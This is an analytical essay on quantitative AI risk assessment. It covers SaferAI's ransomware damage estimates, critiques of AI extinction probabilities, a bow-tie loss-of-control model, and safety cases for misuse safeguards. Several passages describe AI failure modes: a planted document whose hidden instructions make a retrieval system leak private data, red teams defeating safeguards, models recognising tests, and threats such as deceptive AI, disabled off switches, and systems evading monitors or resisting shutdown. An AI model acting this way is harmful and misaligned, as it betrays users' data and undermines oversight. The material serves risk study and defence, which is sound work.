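The discussion revealed disagreements that a single average would have hidden. Some experts thought AI would add few new gangs, because the main obstacle for newcomers is getting established criminals to trust them. LockBit, a criminal service, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new gangs could work alone. The experts also disagreed about whether skill at hacking puzzles would make an AI model better at negotiating a ransom.

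The experts differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues used a correlation to measure whether the experts did this. A score of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened with distance from the group. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. A high score would not show that an expert was right, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value for a factor and gave a figure with AI that was only a third of the figure without it.

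### Language models as stand-in experts

Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the remaining scenarios. The team told the model to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

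The team also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human experts'. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These errors grow when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37 (1 ÷ 0.3³).

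The five simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because all five answers came from the same language model and could share the same mistakes. The model also sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only easier tasks, even though it was told that the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reacting to how relevant each task looked, or that their ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong.

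### Combining the estimates

SaferAI arranged the factors in a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. The benchmark scores are at the top, the factors below them, and the total damage at the bottom. To calculate the total, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the published language-model figures), and the results form a distribution.

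The method draws all the values from one expert at a time, so that expert's general optimism or pessimism carries through all the factors. It otherwise treats errors in the factors as independent, which considerably narrows the range of estimated damage. If the errors all went in the same direction, the yearly damage in the ransomware scenario without AI could be anywhere from about $29,000 to about $16 billion.

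Murray and colleagues use the language model's estimates to give dollar figures for the ransomware scenario, both for AI models of late 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The table shows the most likely values. The last row is multiplied out in the same way as the $102 million above.

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
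| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly damage | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

On these figures, AI multiplies the damage by about 2.5, and later by nearly six. Murray and colleagues divide an increase among the factors by comparing the logarithms of how many times larger each one becomes, although they use average values instead of the most likely ones. When their method is applied to the table, the higher chance of success accounts for about 60% of the first increase, the larger number of gangs for 20%, and the other two factors for the rest.

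The random sampling gives different totals:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million here is close to the $102 million for a world without AI, but this doesn't show that AI makes no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The $102 million comes from multiplying the most likely values, and the $103 million from sampling. For many of the steps, the estimated chance of success could fall much further below its most likely value than it could rise above it. For instance, the chance of getting into the network is most likely 66%, with a range from 18% to 93%. Random draws are therefore often lower than the most likely values, and multiplying nine draws together widens the gap between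 the results of the two methods.

As capability rises, the gap between the two percentiles widens from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, so the uncertainty grows in dollars. It shrinks as a ratio, from a factor of about 200 to about 96, because the low end rises proportionally faster than the high end. The human experts' estimates became more uncertain as capability rose, with a growing chance of extreme damage. The experts also predicted much larger increases than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their average was higher than at least three-quarters of the sampled results because a few very high values pulled it up.

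The percentiles describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how bad a single year could be. The $1.75 billion figure means the estimators saw a 5% chance that the average was higher, but an exceptional year could be much worse even if the average were low. Murray and colleagues think analysts should model such years separately, because people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average.

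### When the estimated risk falls

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was for the amateur who redirects invoices, because AI models can already research targets and write personalised emails. No single factor was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI.

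The estimated damage fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for state espionage. One reason is that the language model's estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools slow down or mislead skilled attackers. AI tools could have this effect, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The original estimates without AI had long upper tails, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges.

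For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI used a distribution whose average is (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) ÷ 6. Suppose that without AI there are most likely 10 attackers, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 100. The average is (1 + 40 + 100) ÷ 6 = 23.5. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12 but gives a range from 5 to 20, the average is (5 + 48 + 20) ÷ 6 ≈ 12.2. The calculated average nearly halves even though the estimator meant to predict an increase.

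### Many narrow questions or one broad one

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked the SaferAI team whether all these steps improve the final estimate. He suspected it would be better to show experts an AI model, tell them everything known about its abilities, and ask how much damage they expect each year. Experts could then use much more than two benchmark scores, which he thought gave little information about the likely effects of a model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He still wanted them to explain their reasoning so that others could check it.

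The team replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. It also cited three studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts had improved people's estimates, but acknowledged that these might not apply to AI risk. The team also did not know whether the gain from narrower questions remains after someone combines the answers.

Roger didn't think that agreement on the parts was a good reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. SaferAI itself chose how to fit them together, so its method can hide this kind of model uncertainty.

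The team answered that experts who disagree about the total may have different scenarios in mind. Narrow questions make them consider the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the facts. But the team conceded that different interpretations might be useful, because an average of the experts' estimates would then cover more of the ways events could unfold. The team had no good counterargument and had not tested the idea.

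Roger's more serious objection was that the model leaves out considerations that could change the total more than any error in the factors. Very profitable attacks would probably attract many more attackers. Companies that lose more money would probably spend more on defence, and governments might step in if the damage became very large. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before criminals do.

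SaferAI's calculation does not adjust the number of ransomware gangs for what a gang earns, and the estimators answered each question separately. Without AI, a gang in the ransomware scenario collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. With the AI of late 2025, multiplying the most likely values gives about $5 million, yet the most likely number of gangs rises only from 10 to 12. There may be good reasons for such a small rise, such as the difficulty of winning other criminals' trust.

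The team agreed that holding attackers' and defenders' behaviour fixed was a major weakness. They could add links between factors, but someone would have to estimate each link's strength, and bad estimates could make the result worse. They also doubted that asking experts for the total would solve the problem, since each expert would then have to work out all these reactions in their head. Murray and colleagues also justify leaving out better defences by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

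A broad question would give SaferAI a less useful answer for some purposes, even if the number were more accurate. A company deciding where to spend its security budget needs to know which step AI makes easier, and an expert's guess at the total doesn't provide that. Roger's argument is stronger for deciding whether to release a model, where the total matters most. The team hopes to ask both kinds of question in future and use the broad answers to correct the detailed model, but said in the exchange that it had lacked the time and money.

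### Checking the estimates against events

Murray and colleagues write in the methodology paper that applying their method to cyber attacks "validated" it. The application shows that people can carry out the method, but it doesn't show that the results are accurate, and the team said in the 2026 exchange that it had not yet compared its estimates with real incidents. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They recommend using the estimates for comparisons, such as deciding which risk to address first. The NRC took a similar position on WASH-1400 in 1979.

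Numerical estimates are useful partly because they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts that damage will increase tenfold and yearly losses stay flat, its makers know they have to revise it. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. According to surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year and halved in a later one. With swings that large, analysts could easily miss a 2.5-fold increase due to AI or attribute it to something else. Criminals also don't publish their failed attempts, so outsiders can rarely check the number of attempts or the success rate for each step.

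Experiments could test some of the steps by comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't. But they are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best espionage unit. They also can't measure the effect of AI models that don't exist yet, so SaferAI relies on benchmarks to forecast that effect.

But AI models can quickly outgrow a benchmark. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 55% of those its developer tested. The BountyBench result was already out of date when SaferAI used it, so the team thought it had probably underestimated what AI could do at the time. Once a model can solve every task, a much stronger model would get the same risk estimate from SaferAI's method. The team is therefore trying to add other evidence, including results from realistic simulated networks and records of actual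 incidents.

Murray and colleagues also assumed that criminals have full use of an AI model's abilities, with no safeguards in the way, because people can still get around the safeguards of even the most advanced models. They suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets access as another factor. This factor should apply only to the additional damage from AI. If half the gangs could get past the safeguards, the $260 million in the ransomware scenario would fall to about $180 million, not to $130 million, because the other half would still do as much damage as they do without AI.

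SaferAI hopes that regulators will eventually compare such estimates with a risk threshold. Suppose the limit for the ransomware scenario were an average of $1 billion in damage per year. The language model's range for late-2025 AI includes that figure, so whichever side had to prove its case with 95% confidence would lose. The human experts' higher estimates could change this result, so the two sides would also have to agree on whose estimates to use.

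Placing each risk in a broad band might be easier to defend than giving it a precise figure. The methodology paper describes a proposal of this kind by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who multiply the chance that an AI capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm, then combine the result with a severity rating. Their bands span orders of magnitude, so two analysts whose estimates differ by a factor of three could often choose the same band. However, the estimates for the ransomware scenario would still not fit in one band, because they range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, more than two orders of magnitude.

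## Loss of control and extinction: where the probabilities come from

SaferAI could base its cyber estimates on police and industry figures, but no such figures exist for the outcome people fear most from AI, in which humans permanently lose control of AI systems and perhaps die out. People estimate its probability anyway, and their estimates reach governments. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called her views techno-optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

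Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these probabilities. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: count how often similar events have happened, calculate it from a theory that both sides trust, or rely on someone's judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI. When they republished the essay more than two years later, they wrote that newer estimates were no more rigorous, but they criticised only this class of forecast. They approve of quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises an expert panel on AI at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI).

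### Past frequencies

One insurer might forecast a driver's crashes from past crashes in the same city, and another from the crashes of drivers of the same age. No rule determines which reference class is correct. The choice hardly matters for cars, where the estimates might differ by 20%, but it matters more in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro in 2015 could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

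For AI extinction, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. The choice of class can greatly change the answer. A mammal species lasts very roughly a million years, which suggests a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction per century. If someone instead counts 100 major inventions, none of which ended humanity, the 3/n rule gives only an upper limit of 3% on the risk from the next one, which is 300 times the mammal figure. The second count also has the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument, because people can only count inventions that humanity survived.

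Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these records helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Those are the main uncertainties in the forecast, so records of more past disasters would not help.

### A theory to calculate from

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid destroying a civilisation, though nobody has seen that happen either. They use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how the frequency falls as the energy rises, then extend that relationship to estimate the frequency of large impacts. They use nuclear test data and physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because it concerns a purely physical system.

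They know of nothing for AI comparable to the physics used to estimate asteroid risk. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a brain. That assumption is much shakier than asteroid physics, and it doesn't show how likely people would be to stay in control.

Analysts without a theory can still write down the steps that lead to a disaster and estimate each one. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) does this by modifying the method reactor engineers use. It keeps the step-by-step pathways but uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities. It also doesn't build up a failure rate from components, partly because an AI model can fail in ways nobody listed.

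To find hazards, assessors work through a list with four main categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do (such as using the internet), and which parts of society or nature it could harm. Each category divides into finer ones, down to individual hazards. For each item, the assessors imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from incompetence, when the system fails at something people want, and from competence, when it succeeds at something people don't want. More thorough assessments also look at pairs of items. Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and they prefer rough answers about many hazards to precise answers about a few.

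### One entry in the workbook

Wisakanto and colleagues trace one pathway for an AI system that answers questions from a store of documents:

| Element of the pathway | In this example |
|---|---|
| Source | The system can take in outside documents |
| First hazard | An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system adds the document to its store |
| Propagation | A routine question leads the system to retrieve the document and follow the instructions |
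| Final hazard | The system forwards private data to an outsider |
| Harm | People lose their privacy |

They do not assign levels to this example, so the numbers here are invented. The assessors first choose a period, say one year. They then multiply the chances of capability, misuse and harm. This system does take in outside documents, so the first factor is 1. If the other two are 50% and 30%, the result is

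1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The workbook has nine likelihood levels. The highest runs from even odds to one in ten, so it includes a probability of 0.15, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. The workbook also has six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and the assessors might choose the second. A fixed table then converts the likelihood and severity levels into a risk level between 0 and 9. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

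The same pathway can have several outcomes. If one in every 100 leaks exposed a power grid's passwords, the assessors would add a second outcome with a probability of 0.0015 and a higher severity.

Reactor analysts add up the frequencies of their accident sequences, but the workbook reports only the highest risk level in each group. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, yet the report card would look the same if there were only one scenario. Team assessments are instead biased upward, because the team uses the highest estimate when members still disagree after comparing their reasons, so adding members can only raise the result. The report card is useful for finding the most worrying pathway, but it doesn't give the overall probability of a catastrophe.

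A workbook entry for loss of control would need estimates of the chance that a system can escape human oversight, the chance that it tries, and the chance that people fail to regain control. Tests could provide some evidence on the first two, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the third. Two careful assessors could differ by several likelihood levels, though the written record would show which step they disagreed about. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the project's own summary, describes the workbook as an alpha version released in November 2024.

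### A precise figure from a diagram

A preprint posted in June 2026 arrives at a much more exact result. It gives a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%. The modellers used a bow-tie diagram, which has threats on the left, the loss of control in the middle and its consequences on the right. Barriers between them stand for safeguards. For each threat, the modellers multiplied the chance that it arises by the chance that every barrier in its path fails. These are their central values:

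| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance that all barriers fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive AI | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Values that nobody can correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Disabled off switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious use | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

The products add up to about 12.4%. The modellers then gave each input a range and drew random values 1,000 times, which produced a median of 12.8%.

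The modellers based their inputs on books, reports and surveys. To support the 15% for self-improvement, they cite Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a 65% chance that powerful AI systems will be feasible by 2070, Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten risk from unaligned AI, and a survey on when human-level AI will arrive. None of these is an estimate of runaway self-improvement. The 60% failure rate for containment rests partly on role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a captive AI, persuaded some human guards to let him out. For many of the other barriers, the modellers note that they found no direct figure and inferred one.

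Some of the reasoning is also circular. The modellers justify their failure rate for alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, partly by citing Ord's one in ten and a survey's 10% for AI doom. They then cite the result's agreement with expert estimates of this kind as support.

The range is narrow because the modellers assumed that errors are independent. Alignment techniques are a barrier in three of the six paths, but the modellers drew a separate value for each path, so a guess that was too high in one could cancel a guess that was too low in another. The total is 4.3% if every input is at the bottom of its range and 30% if every input is at the top. The barriers within a path may also fail together, because a deceptive system that can fool its monitors may be able to fool its trainers too. If all three barriers against deception failed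 whenever the strongest one did, that path would contribute 9% instead of 2.7%.

The total also depends on how many threats and barriers the modellers included. Adding a barrier that fails half the time to each path would halve the result, while adding a seventh threat similar to the others would raise it by about two percentage points. Reactor analysts also had to judge whether their diagrams were complete, but they could check them against a real plant.

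The modellers also misinterpret the preprint's severity figure. They report an average severity of 1.85 out of 10 if humans lose control, and conclude that later safeguards would prevent most of the harm. But under their formula, the 1.85 has already been multiplied by the roughly 13% chance of losing control. Without that factor, their central values add up to about 14, which exceeds the maximum of 10 because they summed six consequences that could occur together.

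### Asking people

Without a record or a trusted theory, forecasters rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting figures guesses. An intuition that a forecaster can't explain still needs some basis in evidence or theory to be worth trusting.

They consider FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, the best exercise of this kind. AI experts and superforecasters, who are people trained in forecasting methods, spent months trying to persuade one another. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

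| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The 12% is at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th percentile. FRI reported that few participants changed their minds, even though it paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

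*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of less extreme outcomes over a shorter period. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For risks in their own field, they estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy.

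The experts considered two scenarios. In the first, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are some of the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome:

| Risk | No new measures (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
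| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, so they are a poor guide to how far individual experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

These forecasts include events far short of extinction. Since some estimates already put the yearly cost of cyber crime at hundreds of billions of dollars, AI-assisted attacks could pass the $100 billion mark without killing anyone. Earlier forecasting tournaments used a much higher threshold, in one case 800 million deaths, and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is at least 60 times as high, and much of that gap may come from the difference in definitions. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters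 in the FRI tournament put the risk of extinction at roughly 3%. The figure is quoted correctly but can mislead, because it was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was an eighth of that.

Readers also can't simply add up the risks to get an overall probability. The panel estimated that, without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the rest at least 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89% or more. If the catastrophes overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%. The panel did not estimate the combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues think the risks are likely to be correlated.

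The scenarios were also vague. A reader of the 2024 essay commented that AI forecasters, unlike climate forecasters, can't define a world without mitigation, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario descriptions short to avoid anchoring the experts on arbitrary figures, but they concede that different experts may have imagined different policies.

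### Whether a good track record helps

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an ordinary track record, even a good one, can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except for events below 1%, which are reported as 1%. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two answer different questions. Under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, it would take about a hundred million questions before the first forecaster had a 95% chance of the better score. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, it would take about a trillion.

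The numbers depend heavily on that set-up. If the two answer the same questions, their scores differ only for events with a true probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those concern such rare events, so a tester who deliberately chose rare events could use far fewer questions. Large exaggerations are easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the 3/n rule suggests that her estimates are too high.

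Testers can therefore measure skill at forecasting rare events, but they can't easily show that the skill carries over to forecasting human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the analogy of someone who predicts elections well and then announces that aliens will land within a year. The election record would be no reason to believe the announcement. This objection is the reference-class problem again, and it is stronger than the one about scoring.

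Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor say this makes it rational to report the high end of one's range, though they explain more precisely in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the average. A forecaster who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible would report about 0.5%.

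Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, also warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%. Suppose that a disaster needs three things to go wrong, and that each has a probability of either 1% or 50%, with both values equally plausible. The average risk is 0.255³, or about 1.7%. But 94% of that average comes from the one case in eight where all three probabilities are 50%. In half of the cases, the risk is 0.005% or less.

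The average is still the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration. But the average alone doesn't show that the risk may be either substantial or negligible, or that finding out which could be very useful. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, so their argument can't establish that the estimates are too high overall.

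### Deciding without a reliable number

Defenders of forecasting reply that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, and would halve the risk. The restriction is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% is one in 1,000. A government that weighs costs and benefits this way and rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were lower or the restriction less effective. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is above that threshold and their 25th percentile is below it, so their disagreement affects whether the restriction in this example is worth its cost.

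Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This largely avoids the need for a probability estimate, but only for cheap policies. They oppose restricting AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Another reader objected that this is a confident claim about a risk that the two call too uncertain to estimate, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. They replied in part that a state must justify restrictions to those who reasonably disagree, which is a claim about the burden of proof.

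A second reply is that smaller harms can help calibrate forecasts of larger ones, as small asteroids do for large ones. The Delphi forecasts can be tested this way. If the panel is right and nobody takes new measures, at least two of the 24 risks, on average, should become catastrophic by late 2030 (18 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1). If none did, that would be some evidence that the experts had overestimated the danger, though weak evidence if the risks tend to occur together. Researchers could also count cases in which AI systems evade oversight and record how quickly people regain control.

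Extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones works because the same physics applies to both. Studying an AI system that people can easily shut down may teach us little about one that can resist shutdown. If the danger rises sharply at some level of ability, a trend fitted to weaker systems will not predict the rise.

If the tournament's participants had disagreed only because they knew different things, months of discussion should have brought them closer together. In a follow-up study, FRI traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Averaging the forecasts won't settle such a dispute, and the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 12% and 0.12% is about 6%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.2%. A government would learn more by asking each side what it expects to see in the next few years, then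 checking who was right. Growing agreement would not necessarily be reassuring, because future forecasters may stay close to the medians FRI has published.

### Complexity or the missing record

Insurers can usefully estimate the risks of road traffic, despite its complexity, because they have records of past accidents. Physicists had no record of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, but they could use nuclear physics to put a limit on the danger. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record nor a theory to work from. The bow-tie modellers could draw a plausible set of steps, but they had to use other people's guesses for the probabilities.

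There will never be a record of human extinction to base estimates on, because nobody would survive to write it. Any well-founded estimate would have to come from a theory that links observable events to extinction. Complexity prevents such a theory, since researchers can't yet work out from a model's internal parts how it will behave once it is much more capable. For lesser catastrophes, the lack of a record is currently the bigger obstacle, but a record may build up over time. Forecasters can compare their estimates with events, as reactor analysts did, provided the AI systems don't change so quickly that last year's record no longer applies.

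## A safety case for misuse safeguards: the developer argues first

Companies have to decide whether to release AI models even though nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcomes. If critics had to prove the danger first, this uncertainty would always favour release. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue before release that the system is acceptably safe.

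Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, regulators had mostly checked whether a design followed specific rules. Critics said this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

### Four parts and a default

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a limit on the yearly probability of a disaster. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence, such as test results or expert judgements, supports those claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the conclusion holds, including who can use the system and for how long. In their sketch for an AI model, the scope allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other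 software, after which the developer has to write a new case.

Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them, so gaps in knowledge count against the developer. If an outside evaluator declines to say whether a model is misaligned, as happened in the case Anthropic reported, the developer has not met its burden of proof and cannot release the model.

Buhl and colleagues think this approach suits advanced AI because developers know far more about their systems than regulators do, and because detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends safety cases in older industries on similar grounds, arguing that rule-making could never have kept up with changes in technology. But reviewers have to use their judgement, so a persuasive but weak argument may pass. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical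 evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four types of argument that a developer could use:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
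- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers have assessed the system as safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. Some can no longer rely on inability alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon.

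### The claims in the misuse example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through what is mainly a control argument for a situation like this. Its imaginary developer has an assistant that, without safeguards, could help people with little training cause large-scale harm by one route. The developer trains the assistant to refuse such requests, screens requests and answers with separate models, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report weaknesses and updates its defences every day.

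The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, called T, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could push the risk above T only by helping novices along this one route. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies, the risk from this route will stay below T.
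- The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as people can use the assistant.

The first claim raises the completeness problem. If the assistant also helps skilled attackers, or if there is a second route, the top claim could be false even if the safeguards work as measured. The only evidence offered for the first claim is experts' assessment of tests of the assistant's capabilities.

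Most of the developer's work goes into supporting the second claim. The developer hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each red team member takes to get useful answers, and scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds the delay a ban would have caused.

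The result is a measure of delay instead of a pass or fail, which makes sense because safeguards rarely stop everyone. According to Bengio and colleagues, skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past the safeguards of recent models about half the time.

The developer also has to show that the measurement errs on the side of caution. For example, red-team members must be more skilled than the average novice, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the ones users will face. The assistant must also behave in tests as it does in real use. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons to think it will: a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that helping novices do harm would serve, and models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The second reason looks weaker now that a model such as GPT-5.2 can identify almost every traditional test from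 its transcript.

### From delay to expected harm

The developer then has to work out whether the delay is long enough to make people give up. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model", which compares the expected harm with the assistant to the expected harm without it. In each case, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫p(t)f(t)dt.

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if someone spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

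The red team's results enter through p(t). Suppose a novice using the unprotected assistant makes Q requests a month, so that r requests take r/Q months. With safeguards, getting the same answers takes an extra E(r) months, which is the delay the red team measured. The model assumes that the novice makes the same progress as before, only later:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q),

where p₁ is the chance of success without safeguards and p₂ is the chance with them.

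In an example with invented numbers, there are 100 attempts a year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. The safeguards add two months of delay to every month of work, so a novice needs three months to make the progress they would have made in one with an unprotected assistant.

| Time before giving up | People | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
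|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 9 months | 5 | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected damage per year | | $12.5 million | $570 million | $75 million |

The 0.1% and 1% in the last column are the figures for the assistant without safeguards at one month and three months. One month with safeguards is worth only about ten days without them, so the top figure is zero under the model's assumption that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work.

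The model's output is the difference the assistant makes, which is $75 million minus $12.5 million, or $62.5 million a year. Without safeguards, the difference would be $557.5 million. If T is $100 million, the developer can release the assistant.

This result depends on guesses as much as on the red team's measurements. With 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the assistant would add $125 million of damage, and the same safeguards would no longer be enough. The average can also mislead, because an extra $62.5 million a year here means roughly a one-in-16 chance each year of an additional $1 billion disaster, rather than a steady loss. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by damage for this reason.

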